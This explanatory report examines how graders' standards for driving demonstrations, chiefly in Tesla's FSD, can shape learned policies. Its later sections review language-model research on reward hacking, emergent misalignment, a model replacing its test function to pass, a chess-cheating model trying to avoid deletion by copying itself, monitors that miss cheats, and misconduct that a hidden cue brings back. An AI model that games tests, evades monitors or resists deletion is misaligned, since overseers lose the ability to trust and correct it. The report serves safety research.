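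Rao and colleagues acknowledge that their paths are only as valid as the program that scores them. They also note that the other vehicles in these tests follow their recorded movements and can't react if the car does something different. A real driver who sees the car roll through a stop sign might brake or hesitate, but in the simulation that driver carries on as before. Adding a stop-sign rule would be easier than changing a grading team's habits, because engineers could rescore all the stored paths at once, though they would first need a map of the stop signs.

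## Reports from driving companies and tests on the road

Companies that sell driving software train much of it on private recordings and publish little about how graders judge those recordings. Most of the public evidence concerns Tesla, because former Tesla graders have talked to reporters and US regulators have repeatedly investigated its cars. Nobody who grades drives for Waymo seems to have given a comparable account. Waymo publishes peer-reviewed studies of its crash rates, according to Reuters, but a crash rate doesn't show how often a car rolls through an empty junction. A letter from two US senators, released by Senator Markey's office (2026), cites a news report that five Waymo cars blocked first responders during a shooting, but this doesn't show what Waymo's graders accept. The lack of testimony about other companies is therefore not evidence that their graders are stricter than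 Tesla's.

### What Tesla asked its graders to look for

Tesla's Full Self-Driving, or FSD, steers, brakes and changes lanes, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over. In older versions, engineers wrote rules to choose the car's path. In version 12, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Developed FSD 12 in 8 Months* (2023), a neural network trained on millions of examples of human driving chooses the path.

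Greenspun (2023) quotes Walter Isaacson's biography of Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, in which the Tesla engineer Dhaval Shroff says that "we only use data from humans when they handled a situation well". Graders, many of them in Buffalo, New York, scored clips of human driving, and Musk asked them to favour what "a five-star Uber driver" would do.

That leaves a lot to the grader's judgment. Passengers give Uber's star ratings, and they probably care more about a smooth, prompt ride than about whether the car stopped completely at an empty junction. One grader could accept a gentle rolling stop and reasonably claim to be following Musk's instruction, while another could reject the same clip because a professional driver ought to obey the law.

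Business Insider interviewed 17 current and former Tesla employees who labelled video in 2024, according to InsideEVs' *Tesla Autopilot Trainers Were Told To Ignore ‘No Turn On Red’ Signs*. In a passage that Quartz quotes, seven workers said Tesla at times seemed relaxed about traffic rules. Some said the company had told them to ignore "No Turn on Red" or "No U-Turn" signs. One former worker thought the idea was to make the car "drive like a human would, not a robot that's just following the rules".

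The meaning of "ignore" depended on the job. At least some of these people marked objects in video, such as lane lines and kerbs. If someone doing that work skips a "No Turn on Red" sign, the software may never learn to recognise it, so the car turns despite the ban. For someone who judges whole drives, ignoring the sign means accepting drives with illegal turns, which the software learns to copy. The illegal turn looks the same to an observer in both cases.

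The instruction may also have been narrower than it sounds. A manager could sensibly tell a team working on lane markings to leave the signs alone. The remark about driving like a human suggests a broader policy, but it was one former worker's guess at the company's reasons.

This was label drift if supervisors told people to let violations pass while Tesla's written guidelines still required drivers to obey the sign. If Tesla wrote that instruction into the guidelines, the definition of a good label changed along with the practice, so this wasn't label drift. The accounts in Quartz and InsideEVs don't establish which happened, or when. Neither outlet reports a response from Tesla.

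### Quotas and changing priorities

The same workers, who Futurism says earned about $20 an hour, described close monitoring. Software called HuMans set an expected time for each clip, and people who regularly took longer risked a poor performance review. A measure called Flide Time counted the minutes they were active in the labelling program. Tesla expected between five and seven and a half hours of Flide Time, depending on the worker's level. Some workers said they could lose their jobs for falling five minutes short.

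Time graders spent in other programs didn't count toward their recorded time. The clips came from many countries, and a single batch could mix several sets of road rules. A grader who wasn't sure whether drivers in some country may turn on a red light would have had to look it up off the record while the expected time for that clip ran out, so it was quicker to guess. Guesses can be too strict or too lenient, though, and nobody has published the labels these workers produced.

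Tesla also paid more attention to some failures than others. Business Insider reported in July 2024 that Tesla told workers to prioritise flaws that affected Musk or people who post videos of their cars driving hands-free. Reuters interviewed nine former labellers and a former self-driving engineer for a May 2026 report, in which four former employees said their superiors often launched projects in reaction to news reports or social-media posts. One project dealt with sunlight, after a reflection from a passenger's watch blinded a camera and shut FSD down. Another followed reports that Teslas had failed to stop at railway crossings.

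When a company chooses what to fix based on the videos people post, it affects which clips graders see more than it affects how strictly they judge each one. A car that fails to respond to a railway crossing makes a striking video, but few people would share one of a car creeping over a stop line at two miles an hour, so the company will probably fix minor breaches last.

High turnover could shift the standard, as a single newcomer did in the project on stigma. Five former labellers told Reuters about a disjointed workplace with changing priorities, and blamed the constant departures on monotonous work and low pay. In the six months before Tesla launched its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, the labelling staff in Utah doubled to about 300, so at least half of them had been there for six months or less. New staff have no memory of what the team used to reject, though they don't necessarily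 grade more leniently.

### Speeding as a low priority

Of the former labellers' complaints, the one about speeding comes closest to describing tolerated rule-breaking. Five of them regularly saw speeding in clips, and their superiors gave it little priority. One had often seen cars exceed the limit by 20 to 30 miles an hour after Tesla introduced Mad Max, a more aggressive driving mode. Another had seen a car doing 60 in a 25 zone.

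These clips show FSD driving, so the software was already speeding before anyone graded them. Graders may have marked the speeding as a fault and engineers put off fixing it, in which case the labels were sound and the company ignored them. But if graders learned not to mark it, some of those clips may have entered training as examples of good driving, and the next version would have copied them. It isn't clear from Reuters' interviews which happened.

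They also don't show how common speeding was. The labellers saw only the clips that managers assigned them, so "regularly" could describe normal driving or a project that collected bad driving on purpose. Reuters didn't see the videos, and Tesla didn't answer its detailed questions.

A car that speeds because its owner chose the aggressive Mad Max mode is doing roughly what Tesla's engineers intended, regardless of what the graders thought. The car's speed in the 60-mile-an-hour clip could come from that mode, a misread speed limit, or a habit the software learned from human drivers. To narrow down the cause, an engineer would need to know which mode the driver had chosen and what speed limit the software was using.

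### The rolling stop that engineers designed

The rolling stops that Tesla recalled in 2022 clearly came from a programmed feature. Tesla's recall report to NHTSA describes a function that drivers had to switch on in their settings. It worked only at all-way stops with good visibility, where every road into the junction had a limit of 30 miles an hour or less, and the car stopped fully if any condition failed. The top speed for rolling through was 5.6 miles an hour, or 2.5 metres a second, which looks like a number that an engineer chose. A policy that had learned the habit from human drivers would be unlikely to have such a sharp cut-off.

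Tesla released FSD Beta's "rolling stop" function in October 2020. The company met with NHTSA on 10 and 19 January 2022 and decided on 20 January to issue a recall disabling the function. Tesla's *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta “Rolling Stop” Functionality* describes the recall as proactive, though Consumer Reports points out that it came the day after the second meeting. Tesla said it knew of no crashes or injuries related to the function.

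Tesla could disable that behaviour in a software update. A policy that has learned rolling stops from demonstrations has no setting that turns them off, and the habit is hard to filter out of the demonstrations if nearly everyone does it. Tesla's head of driver-assistance software reportedly said that only 0.5% of drivers stop fully. If that is right, graders would have to accept full stops about 3,800 times as readily as rolling ones to train a policy that stops fully 95% of the time, according to the odds formula used earlier for stop signs. For the Omaha drivers, who stopped fully on 37% of approaches, the ratio would be about 32.

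Even very strict graders would struggle with the lower figure. If they accepted 95% of full stops and only 1% of rolling stops, a policy that samples from the accepted clips would stop about 32% of the time. It would be more practical to filter the clips by recorded speed or add a separate rule that makes the car stop. A recent Tesla rolling through a stop sign therefore wouldn't necessarily mean that its graders had become lenient, since even nearly perfect graders might not be strict enough.

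### Red lights and wrong lanes

On 7 October 2025, NHTSA opened a broader investigation, PE25012, into traffic violations by FSD, which Tesla had installed in an estimated 2.9 million vehicles. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), which opened the case, lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes or fires, and 23 injuries. Most of the reports involve cars that ran red lights or moved into oncoming lanes.

In six of the red-light cases, the car hit other vehicles in the junction. At least some of the cars had stopped completely before entering on red. Several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla has since acted to fix the problem. A habit copied from human drivers should show up at red lights in many places, so a repeated failure at one junction looks more like the result of cameras misreading the light or a mistake in the map. Some drivers also complained that the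 car had failed to detect the light or display it correctly.

Other complaints are easier to explain by imitation. Some cars went straight on from a turn-only lane, and others crossed a double yellow line while driving straight ahead. People do both, and may cross the line to get round a parked van, for example. FSD also allegedly tried to turn into a road past wrong-way signs, which few people do. Missed signs and lane markings could explain all of these incidents, so imitation is only a possible explanation, even for the first two.

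In *Information Request ID PE25012-01*, NHTSA (2025) asked Tesla for data that could help separate these causes. For every crash, Tesla must supply a timeline that starts 30 seconds before the first violation. It must show how the software classified each signal, sign and lane marking, whether that was correct, whether it conflicted with the map, and what the car planned to do next. If the software recorded a red light as green, its perception failed. If it recorded the light as red and planned to go anyway, the fault was in how it chose its actions, which graders could have influenced.

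None of the eleven requests mentions training clips or instructions to graders. One covers the reasons for every relevant software change, so the answer might reveal a change in labelling. But Tesla could probably respond fully to that request by describing new software versions.

Tesla has needed several extensions to respond to NHTSA. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026) states that in January a keyword search had left 8,313 records for Tesla's staff to check by hand, at about 300 a day. Tesla seems not to have had tags it could use to look up those records by type of traffic violation, although it may tag its training clips differently. In February, Tesla asked for more time to convert vehicle logs and video into readable files, according to another NHTSA memo (2026).

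In March, NHTSA gave Tesla until 13 April to describe its own tests and software changes. They agreed to limit the answers to versions called FSD (Supervised), which leaves out the older FSD (Beta) versions, including those that could make rolling stops. Tesla's answers may therefore contain little about what changed when it moved from written rules to imitation. Reuters listed the investigation as active in late May, and NHTSA doesn't seem to have announced a cause since.

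A different investigation, into crashes in poor visibility, did advance in March 2026. In the crashes that NHTSA (2026) describes, FSD failed to detect that road conditions had impaired its cameras, or warned the driver too late. In each crash it also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. These are the clearest perception errors in the public record, and stricter grading of human drivers would do little to prevent them.

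### Speed limits in Belgium

Outsiders can test how a car behaves instead of relying on complaints. In July 2026 Johanna.be, a Belgian group that campaigns for the safety of pedestrians and cyclists, drove a Tesla with FSD for about 400 kilometres over three days. Claims Journal's *Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving System Often Misreads Speed Limits, Belgian Safety Group Finds* (2026) reports that the car broke the limit on most of the 30 km/h roads tested around Brussels, where it averaged 44 km/h.

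A wrong speed limit in the software would explain the speeding more simply than a tolerance for speeding would. The screen showed that the software had recognised the 30 signs, yet it often displayed a limit of 50. If the software was driving to that limit, 44 was well below it. The cameras had read the sign correctly, so the mistake probably came later, perhaps when the software combined the sign with map data.

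Imitation could produce the same average. Tesla released a study that September saying that cars using FSD don't speed excessively and match the speed of surrounding traffic. Software that copies ordinary drivers would probably do the same. If people around Brussels do 44 in a 30 zone, a car that copies them will too, whatever limit it displays. Johanna.be's recordings might be enough to test this. If the car slowed to 30 wherever the screen showed 30, the wrong limit caused the speeding. If it still did 44 there, the software had probably learned to disregard the limit, or its engineers had allowed it to.

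The car also tried to overtake cyclists on streets where Belgian law forbids it. This doesn't necessarily mean that graders tolerated such overtaking, either. If the software was trained mostly in countries without such streets, its data would contain few examples of drivers obeying the rule, and its graders might never have heard of it. The car wasn't simply reckless, since the group found it cautious around pedestrians and cyclists, often giving way early.

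Three days of driving by a campaign group can't establish how often FSD breaks the speed limit across Europe. Tesla didn't respond to a request for comment. The Dutch regulator RDW, which approved FSD in April, said it would consider the report. A spokesperson for the Flemish transport ministry said the driver "remains 100% responsible".

In October 2026, NHTSA began evaluating a petition that accuses Tesla's robotaxis of exceeding the speed limit in active school zones. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) lists four reported incidents, three of them from social media, among an estimated 1,000 vehicles. Passengers presumably don't choose the driving mode, so an owner's preference for speed can't explain these cases. But many school-zone limits apply only at certain times, and a car could read the sign correctly and still get the time wrong. NHTSA had not decided whether to grant the petition when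 it opened the evaluation.

### Which records would settle the cause

Lambert (2026), in *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man*, reports that a Model 3 ran a stop sign in Buena Vista, New Jersey, and killed an 82-year-old man, and that Tesla's own data confirm its driver-assistance system was on. These facts don't establish the cause. The system might tolerate rolling stops, or it might never have detected the sign. The car's speed at the line would help to tell these faults apart, because a rolling stop is made at about walking pace.

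It also matters which system was on. Lambert calls it "Full Self-Driving/Autopilot" in the headline. Autopilot, Tesla's simpler standard system, mainly follows the road and keeps its distance from other cars, and may not have been designed to stop at the sign.

The public is unlikely to find out much more from federal crash reports. Hill and Parkinson (2026) note in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* that redactions limit what people can learn from them. In their letter, the senators accuse Tesla of being the only company that regularly redacts the details, which it does by claiming they are confidential business information. Companies also don't have to report near misses, or traffic violations that don't end in a crash. Graders are most likely to tolerate breaches that seem harmless, so the reporting system misses most of the behaviour that would reveal a looser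 standard.

Tesla's own records could distinguish between the main causes.

| Possible cause | Evidence to look for in Tesla's records |
|---|---|
| Designed feature | Code or settings that permit the breach, and breaches only when those conditions hold |
| Instruction to graders | A dated instruction, followed by more breaches of that rule in versions trained on the new labels |
| Imitation of ordinary drivers | A similar rate of breaches in the accepted human clips, without any instruction to allow them |
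| Perception error | The wrong light, sign or speed limit in the car's log just before the breach |

Several causes can act together. Engineers might design a faster driving mode and then train it on clips that graders accepted as brisk but competent. A car might also misread a speed limit as 50 and then drive at 55 because the drivers it learned from did so in 50 zones.

Software versions are harder to compare than the table suggests. Former employees told Reuters that some behaviours improved and others got worse with each update. Screens in the Utah office showed how far FSD drove between driver interventions, and one former employee said the figure went "up and down like the stock market". A rise in illegal turns after a new instruction could therefore be a coincidence, unless it persisted over several versions and affected only the rule in question.

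Preparing the car for particular roads could also hide a change in the standard for human demonstrations. Before the Austin launch, labellers marked traffic lights, signs and other features in video of the area, and one former employee said Tesla had trained the car for specific manoeuvres on particular streets. Fewer violations in Austin might then reflect this preparation, even if the standard stayed the same or fell.

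Gradual drift among graders would be the hardest cause to find, because there would be no new instruction to show when it began. Tesla could look for it by having current graders judge old clips again. To learn whether the changed verdicts affected how the car drives, Tesla would then have to train two versions of the software that differed only in which verdicts they used.

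## Training experiments with flawed or rule-bending demonstrations

Researchers outside the car industry have run roughly similar experiments, training one type of system on several sets of examples and comparing the resulting policies. The systems are mostly chatbots and simulated robots, and a program usually picked the examples. The experiments therefore show how accepted demonstrations affect the trained policy, but provide little evidence about human graders.

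### How purity affects robots

In *Language-Critique Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robot arms on a mixture of expert and poorer demonstrations. A program labelled each action as good or bad, and a filter kept stretches with a set number of good actions in a row. That number works like a grader's standard, since a filter that requires two good actions in a row lets through much more poor work than one that requires ten.

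The researchers knew which demonstrations came from experts, so they could calculate the share of expert demonstrations among those each filter accepted. The table shows how often robots trained by plain behaviour cloning then succeeded at sweeping a block to a target and at putting a lid on a box.

| Good actions required in a row | Sweeping: expert share | Sweeping: success | Lid: expert share | Lid: success |
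|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22.7% | 53.3% | 32.9% | 50.0% |
| 3 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 48.9% | 55.3% |
| 5 | 51.9% | 72.7% | 68.4% | 87.3% |
| 10 | 84.3% | 94.7% | 86.8% | 84.7% |

The robots' success at sweeping rose with each stricter filter. On the lid task, nearly all the improvement came between the second and third filters, and the small drop at the last filter is within the variation between training runs. Any run of ten good actions also contains runs of two, so the strictest filter probably kept the least data, which would mean the robots did better with fewer examples.

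The type of learner mattered too. A diffusion policy, which builds an action gradually from random noise, improved from 56% to 91% on the lid task as the expert share rose from 33% to 49%. Behaviour cloning gained only about five points over the same range.

Yang and colleagues were mainly testing a way to make better use of impure data. Their method also trains the robot on short descriptions of how far the task has progressed, whether the action was good and how to correct it. It raised behaviour cloning's success at sweeping from 53% to 72% with the most lenient filter, but did slightly worse than plain cloning with the strictest, at 88% against 95%. In a separate test on the lid task, accurate descriptions gave 80% success and randomly shuffled ones 56%, about the same as using none.

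These scores measure whether the robot finished its task, so they show the effects of clumsy demonstrations better than the effects of rule-breaking ones. A car that rolls through a stop sign still reaches its destination, so a success rate like this could stay level or even rise as graders became more lenient.

Sojib, Arthanat and Begum (2026), in *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning*, ranked human-recorded demonstrations by how jerky the movement was and discarded the jerkiest half. This raised average success across eight simulated tests from 58% to 74%. Almost all of the gain came from a dataset recorded by 15 non-experts, where success rose from about 25% to 55%. Keeping the half labeled highest-quality in the datasets instead gave a similar average, 72%.

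A higher average rating didn't guarantee a better policy, though. CUPID, a competing method, also kept demonstrations with better ratings than a random half would have had, yet success fell to 53%, lower than with no filtering. CUPID may have discarded useful variety, or the robots may have needed more data. Sojib and colleagues don't report results from training on a random half, which would have helped separate these explanations.

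They also asked five older adults at a retirement facility to teach a real robot arm to open a microwave. Each person gave 15 to 20 demonstrations, which the researchers used to fine-tune an existing model. Dropping the jerkiest 40% of the demonstrations raised average success from 15% to 38%, and results improved at least somewhat for all five people. With only 20 attempts per person under each condition, the individual results are rough.

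The jerkiness measure, by design, does not account for whether the person completed the task. A similar filter applied to driving clips might well rank a gentle rolling stop above a jerky full one.

### Why random noise did little harm

An older experiment is more reassuring about graders' mistakes. In *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration*, Wu, Charoenphakdee and colleagues (2019) took a third of their demonstrations from a fully trained policy and the rest from two partly trained ones. A fifth of the demonstrations had a confidence score, the probability that the action came from the fully trained policy. Their two methods used these scores to determine which demonstrations should have more influence.

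Wu and colleagues then added random noise to the scores on a task with a simulated four-legged robot. Both methods still learned well, and the researchers concluded that the methods could cope with human labellers who sometimes get scores wrong. However, the scores came from a classifier rather than human labellers, and the noise was normally distributed with an average of zero.

Random grading errors mostly cancel out. Suppose each demonstration counts in proportion to its score, and there are 70 rolling stops that deserve 0.1 and 30 full stops that deserve 0.9. The rolling stops have a total weight of 7 and the full stops 27, so rolling stops make up 21% of the training weight. But if graders all score rolling stops 0.3 too high, the errors add up, raising the rolling stops' total weight to 28 and their share to 51%.

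One of the two methods trains a classifier on the scored fifth of the demonstrations and uses it to score the rest, so the other rolling stops would probably get inflated scores too.

Even careless scoring may favour rolling stops on a real form. If scores must lie between 0 and 1, a grader who should give a rolling stop 0.1 has far more room to err upwards than downwards, while one who should give a full stop 0.9 has far more room to err downwards. Carelessness alone would then narrow the gap between their scores.

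### When half the users approve of bad advice

*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) tests shared bias more directly, although its approvers were simulated. The researchers trained 11 language models to win the approval of users played by another model. Half of the users judged advice sensibly, while the rest were "gameable", meaning they rewarded answers that pleased them in the short term, even if following the advice would hurt them.

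The models could often distinguish the two groups using cues in the conversation, and learned to treat them differently rather than settle on something halfway between the groups' standards. In an example from the paper, a 23-year-old aspiring model asks about smoking to stay thin, and the chatbot answers "Go for it!" When a cautious new parent asks about smoking to relieve stress, it suggests talking to a healthcare provider.

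A similar split could develop in driving data if lenient and strict teams grade different kinds of clips. If the lenient team grades clips of suburban streets and the strict team grades clips of city centres, the policy might learn to roll through stop signs only in the suburbs. Its average behaviour would then not match how it drives in either place.

Larger models were not reliably safer. When the chatbot acted as a life coach, harmful exploitation of the gameable users fell with model size (rank correlation −0.84). It rose with size when a general chatbot gave advice (0.81) or discussed politics (0.72). The researchers traced the difference to features such as the chatbot's assigned role and how obvious the users' weakness was.

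In the life-coach setting, larger models often earned high approval without encouraging harm, so a biased approver doesn't always lead to a bad result. Eshuijs and colleagues think part of the protection comes from the training method. The models learned only from their own answers, and a model that rarely gives harmful advice has little of it to reinforce. They found that training on answers from elsewhere bypasses this protection. Imitation learning is training of this kind, because someone else supplies the behaviour.

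### From small exploits to wider misconduct

A flawed demonstration might also teach a language model more than the flaw. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that models trained to write insecure code without warning the user also praised Nazis and gave dangerous advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this spread from a narrow fault to much worse behaviour "emergent misalignment". Few companies would knowingly accept insecure code as a good demonstration, so *School of Reward Hacks* (Taylor, Chua and colleagues, 2025) tested demonstrations with milder flaws.

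Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure without doing the job it was meant to assess. Taylor and colleagues built 1,073 short conversations around 35 kinds of low-stakes task, such as writing an email or a simple function. In each one, the user explains how they will score the answer, for instance by looking for polite phrases or short sentences. The answer does well on that test but is otherwise poor. A language model wrote the conversations, and another check removed any with harmful or dishonest answers.

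After training on these demonstrations, models exploited scoring rules they had not seen before and preferred graders likely to overlook poor work. In a chess game running on a computer it could tamper with, the trained model tried to cheat 94% of the time, even without a prompt to do so. When told to cheat, it succeeded only 8% of the time, down from 27% before training, probably because training on single replies had made it worse at long tasks. Control models trained on ordinary answers had similar trouble.

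GPT-4.1, the OpenAI model that showed the wider effects, also wrote that AIs should rule over humans and encouraged a user to poison her husband. It generally gave such answers less often than models trained on insecure code or harmful medical advice, but was more likely to try to avoid deletion by copying itself.

Mixing in many ordinary conversations did not remove the effect, which is worrying for any company that assumes good examples will dilute a few bad ones. But training on the coding exploits alone did not produce the wider misconduct, which appeared only when the training included a variety of tasks. Graders who tolerate breaches of one rule may therefore do less damage than graders who have become relaxed about many, although nobody has tested this with human graders.

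All of these models learned by imitation from a purpose-built dataset. In November 2025, Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, published a more realistic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues. They first gave a model knowledge of reward-hacking strategies through specially written documents or prompts. They then trained it by reinforcement learning in environments from Anthropic's own training, where it learned to use those strategies. According to Eshuijs and colleagues, the model then misbehaved both on safety tests and on realistic tasks where it acted as an agent.

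*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that ordinary safety training removed the misbehaviour from tests that resembled chats, but up to 70% of it remained on some agent tasks. A company that tested only conversations would have concluded that the misbehaviour was gone.

### Good answers that teach a bad habit

In the experiments above, at least some of the examples showed the bad behaviour. Another experiment removed it from the examples and still produced a worse model. Researchers gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, programming problems that each came with several test cases, one of them wrong. A correct program would fail the wrong test, so the model could pass it only by adding a special case for that input.

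The researchers first told the model to pass the tests no matter what, and it cheated in 28% of its answers. They then kept only honest answers, chosen from ten attempts at each problem. An automatic judge checked the answers, and the researchers checked many by hand, removing two or three cheats the judge had missed. This left 146 honest examples. They deleted the instruction to pass the tests from these examples and trained the model on them.

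After training, the model cheated significantly more often on new problems of the same kind. When the researchers left the instruction in the training examples, training on the same answers made the model cheat less.

The most likely explanation is the reasoning that the model wrote before each program. Half of the 146 examples mentioned the tests, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% described one as wrong. Some discussed working around the bad test before turning to a proper solution. With the instruction removed, the model was learning to think about gaming the tests without being asked.

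Critics reasonably objected that such examples are hardly clean, though the researchers judged seven of ten randomly chosen examples innocent, two clearly suspicious and one borderline. Training on the programs without the reasoning would show how much the reasoning mattered, but they had not run that test when they published the result.

The effect also depended on how much a model cheated to begin with. The same examples increased cheating in GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already cheated a lot. For those two, learning to end with an honest answer probably outweighed learning to think about a dishonest one. In every model, deleting the instruction led to more cheating than leaving it in.

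The researchers also reported that the 146 honest answers produced nearly as much cheating as a set made up entirely of cheating answers. That comparison exaggerates the effect because the cheating set still included the instruction to pass the tests, so the model could learn to limit its cheating to prompts with that instruction. The researchers say this mechanism almost certainly isn't why today's leading models cheat.

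In a simpler example, *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) trained a small model on conversations in which a user proposes an answer to a maths problem and the model praises the user, confirms the answer and works through it. The user's answer was correct every time, but the model still learned to agree with users who were wrong.

Something similar could happen at stop signs even if every accepted clip is safe. Graders might accept a rolling stop only when the junction is truly empty. But if the cars in those clips never meet a hidden cyclist, the policy has no examples that teach it to be careful about one. A clip can also end in a full stop because a driver who always means to roll through braked hard when a pedestrian appeared. A grader who checks only whether the car stopped will accept that clip despite the late braking.

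### Screening with imperfect monitors

Companies can also check for bad behaviour during training. One experiment tested how accurate such a check has to be, using Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on hard programming problems. A loophole in the environment let the model replace the function that tested its code. Before training, the model tried this in 0.09% of answers. After training with no safeguards, it used the loophole to pass with a wrong answer 79% of the time.

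The researchers tried two remedies. The first was to screen out any answer that a monitor flagged, much as filtered imitation leaves out rejected demonstrations. The second was a penalty that lowered the reward for flagged answers but kept them in training.

With a perfect monitor, screening cut cheating to 0.9% and the penalty cut it to about zero. Screening did slightly worse because it removed only answers that succeeded by cheating. The model sometimes solved the problem correctly but also replaced the test function, and screening kept those answers, so the habit kept growing. Similarly, a grader who rejects only rolling stops that look dangerous keeps the ones that look safe.

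Less accurate monitors still helped, but their overall accuracy was a poor guide to how well they worked. A monitor with 90% accuracy, used with a penalty, left an average of 15% cheating because one of its three training runs failed. A different monitor, which read the model's internal activity, was only 80% accurate but allowed no cheating. A language model acting as judge was right about half the time, but most of its mistakes were false alarms, and it caught roughly 85–95% of the cheating. It still gave some protection when used with a penalty, but two out of three runs failed when it was used for screening.

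The failure at 90% accuracy comes down to simple arithmetic. An answer earned 0.5 points for correct formatting and another 3 for passing the tests, and the penalty took 3 away. If the monitor caught nine cheats in ten, the average cheat earned

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

An honest wrong answer earned only 0.5 points, so on problems the model couldn't solve, it still scored higher on average by cheating. If a monitor catches a share c of the cheats, the penalty must exceed 3/c points to make cheating score lower than an honest wrong answer. That threshold is 3.3 points if the monitor catches 90% of cheats and 4.3 if it catches 70%. A bigger penalty also does more damage when the monitor wrongly flags honest work. In these experiments, less accurate monitors generally left the model worse at programming.

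For human graders, this suggests counting missed breaches and wrongly rejected drives separately.

The experiment probably understates the risk from a habit that graders share, because the researchers made the 90% monitor by reversing correct verdicts at random. Every kind of cheat therefore had the same chance of being caught, whereas graders who all excuse one sort of rolling stop would miss it every time. The model may also have started to find such blind spots itself, since the language-model judge was worse at checking long answers and the answers grew unusually long in one failed run.

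### Giving permission during training

A less intuitive remedy, called inoculation prompting, is to ask for the bad behaviour during training. Wichers and colleagues trained a model on programming solutions that passed the visible test by hard-coding its answer, and added an instruction to every training prompt to write code that worked only on that test. When they later used the model, they left the instruction out. It wrote more correct programs and cheated less than a model trained on the same solutions without the instruction.

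The instruction seems to work because it accounts for the answer. If the prompt includes an instruction to cheat, the model can learn to cheat when told to and be less likely to cheat by default. Irrelevant instructions, such as avoiding a particular programming language, worked much less well.

Two of the four instructions made the model better than before training, even though every solution it learned from was a cheat. When half of the solutions were honest, all four instructions improved the model. The method also reduced toxic replies, excessive agreement with users, and reliance on a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews.

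Small changes in wording could greatly reduce the benefit. Telling a model to "behave as if" the user's solution was correct reduced its tendency to agree with wrong answers, but changing "behave" to "respond" made the instruction much less effective. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, found that instructions mentioning "malice" protected against emergent misalignment better than those that mentioned only being "evil". Instructions that brought out more of the bad behaviour before training usually gave better protection, but this was only a rough guide.

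Such prompts have had mixed results in reinforcement learning. MacDiarmid and colleagues reported that the prompts cut emergent misalignment by 75–90% in experiments at Anthropic, which has started using them to train Claude. In the Qwen3-4B experiment, the prompts gave only modest protection against cheating itself, and results varied widely between runs. Both findings can be true, since a prompt could stop cheating from spreading into other misconduct without stopping the cheating.

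The approach could suit a company that suspects its graders have drifted but can't tell which clips are affected. Engineers could attach a "rolling stops allowed" signal to all the training clips from junctions, then switch it off in the car. Some of those clips would be good ones, but Wichers and colleagues found that adding such prompts to clean data did little harm in most of their tests. The engineers would still have to know which breach to name, so the method wouldn't help with drift that nobody has noticed. Nobody appears to have tried it on a driving policy.

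### Misconduct that returns with the right cue

Permissive prompts can also hide bad behaviour without removing it. Tan and colleagues found that telling a model trained with such prompts "You write secure code" could bring back the misconduct that came from training on insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues tested this more widely and found the same weakness in two other remedies, mixing in good examples and training further on good examples afterwards.

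In one test, GPT-4o was trained on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. It gave no harmful answers to ordinary questions. When a user said they were bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were harmful, compared with none when the user was on a road trip. The training data contained no advice about boredom, so the mention of fishing triggered broader misbehaviour than the recipes had shown.

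Insecure code gave a stronger result. When it made up 20% of the training data, fewer than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers to standard questions were misaligned, but asking for answers in a code-like format raised the rate to 22%. Training on 10,000 ordinary helpful conversations after the insecure code worked better than mixing the code with other data, and reduced the rate for the code-like format to 0.4%.

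Testers can look for a cue like this only if they know what the bad examples had in common, and a company whose graders have drifted usually won't know. The policy could pass the company's general safety tests and still misbehave in the one situation where the graders had become more lenient.

Dubiński and colleagues suggest several reasons why permissive prompts may have worked better at Anthropic than in their own tests. One is that Anthropic's model learned from its own answers. In a test where models gave obviously false answers to trivia questions, learning from its own answers cut GPT-4.1's misalignment under the original prompt from 21.6% to 11.6%. Anthropic's results also support this explanation. When its researchers added a permissive prompt to finished transcripts and trained a model on those, misalignment persisted, especially on agent tasks. A second possible reason is that Anthropic's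 model wrote out its reasoning during training. In another test, misalignment fell from 18.4% to 3.1% when the reasoning was included. But the rate was already 6.3% with the same answers and the reasoning removed, so the reasoning itself explains only the drop from 6.3% to 3.1%. Finally, Anthropic's prompts permitted reward hacking, which Dubiński and colleagues consider less harmful in itself than writing insecure code.

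### How closely does a rolling stop resemble an exploit?

The answers in *School of Reward Hacks* defeat the purpose of the task. A driver who rolls through an empty junction, as most drivers in the Omaha recordings did, breaks a rule but still gets where they are going, usually without harming anyone. A language model could easily learn different things from these two kinds of demonstration.

Dubiński and colleagues offer a hypothesis that would explain this. Permissive prompts may work less well when the text a model has read strongly links an act to bad character. In their experiments, a model trained on answers that matched Hitler's biography claimed to be Hitler nearly every time it saw the original training prompt. Misalignment reached 31% after insecure code and 11.6% after the trivia lies. The link is presumably weaker for a rolling stop, so the risk of wider misconduct should be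 smaller. But the three experiments differ in many other ways, and the first result counts claims to be Hitler, while the other two measure misalignment.

The reason given for an act also seems to matter. When the training prompts said that the insecure code was for teaching, GPT-4.1 showed almost no misalignment on standard questions. Misalignment reappeared in 7.1% of its answers when the questions had a similar classroom framing, while GPT-4o's rate stayed below 0.5%. A clip of a driver rolling through a stop sign wouldn't record the driver's reason.

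A driving policy trained only on camera images and steering has not learned associations about villains from text, so a rolling stop is more likely to teach it rolling stops, and perhaps similar breaches such as creeping through a right turn on red. Planners built on language models do have those associations. An experimenter could train both kinds of system on the same clips, with and without the rolling stops that graders had accepted, and count how often each one broke other rules.
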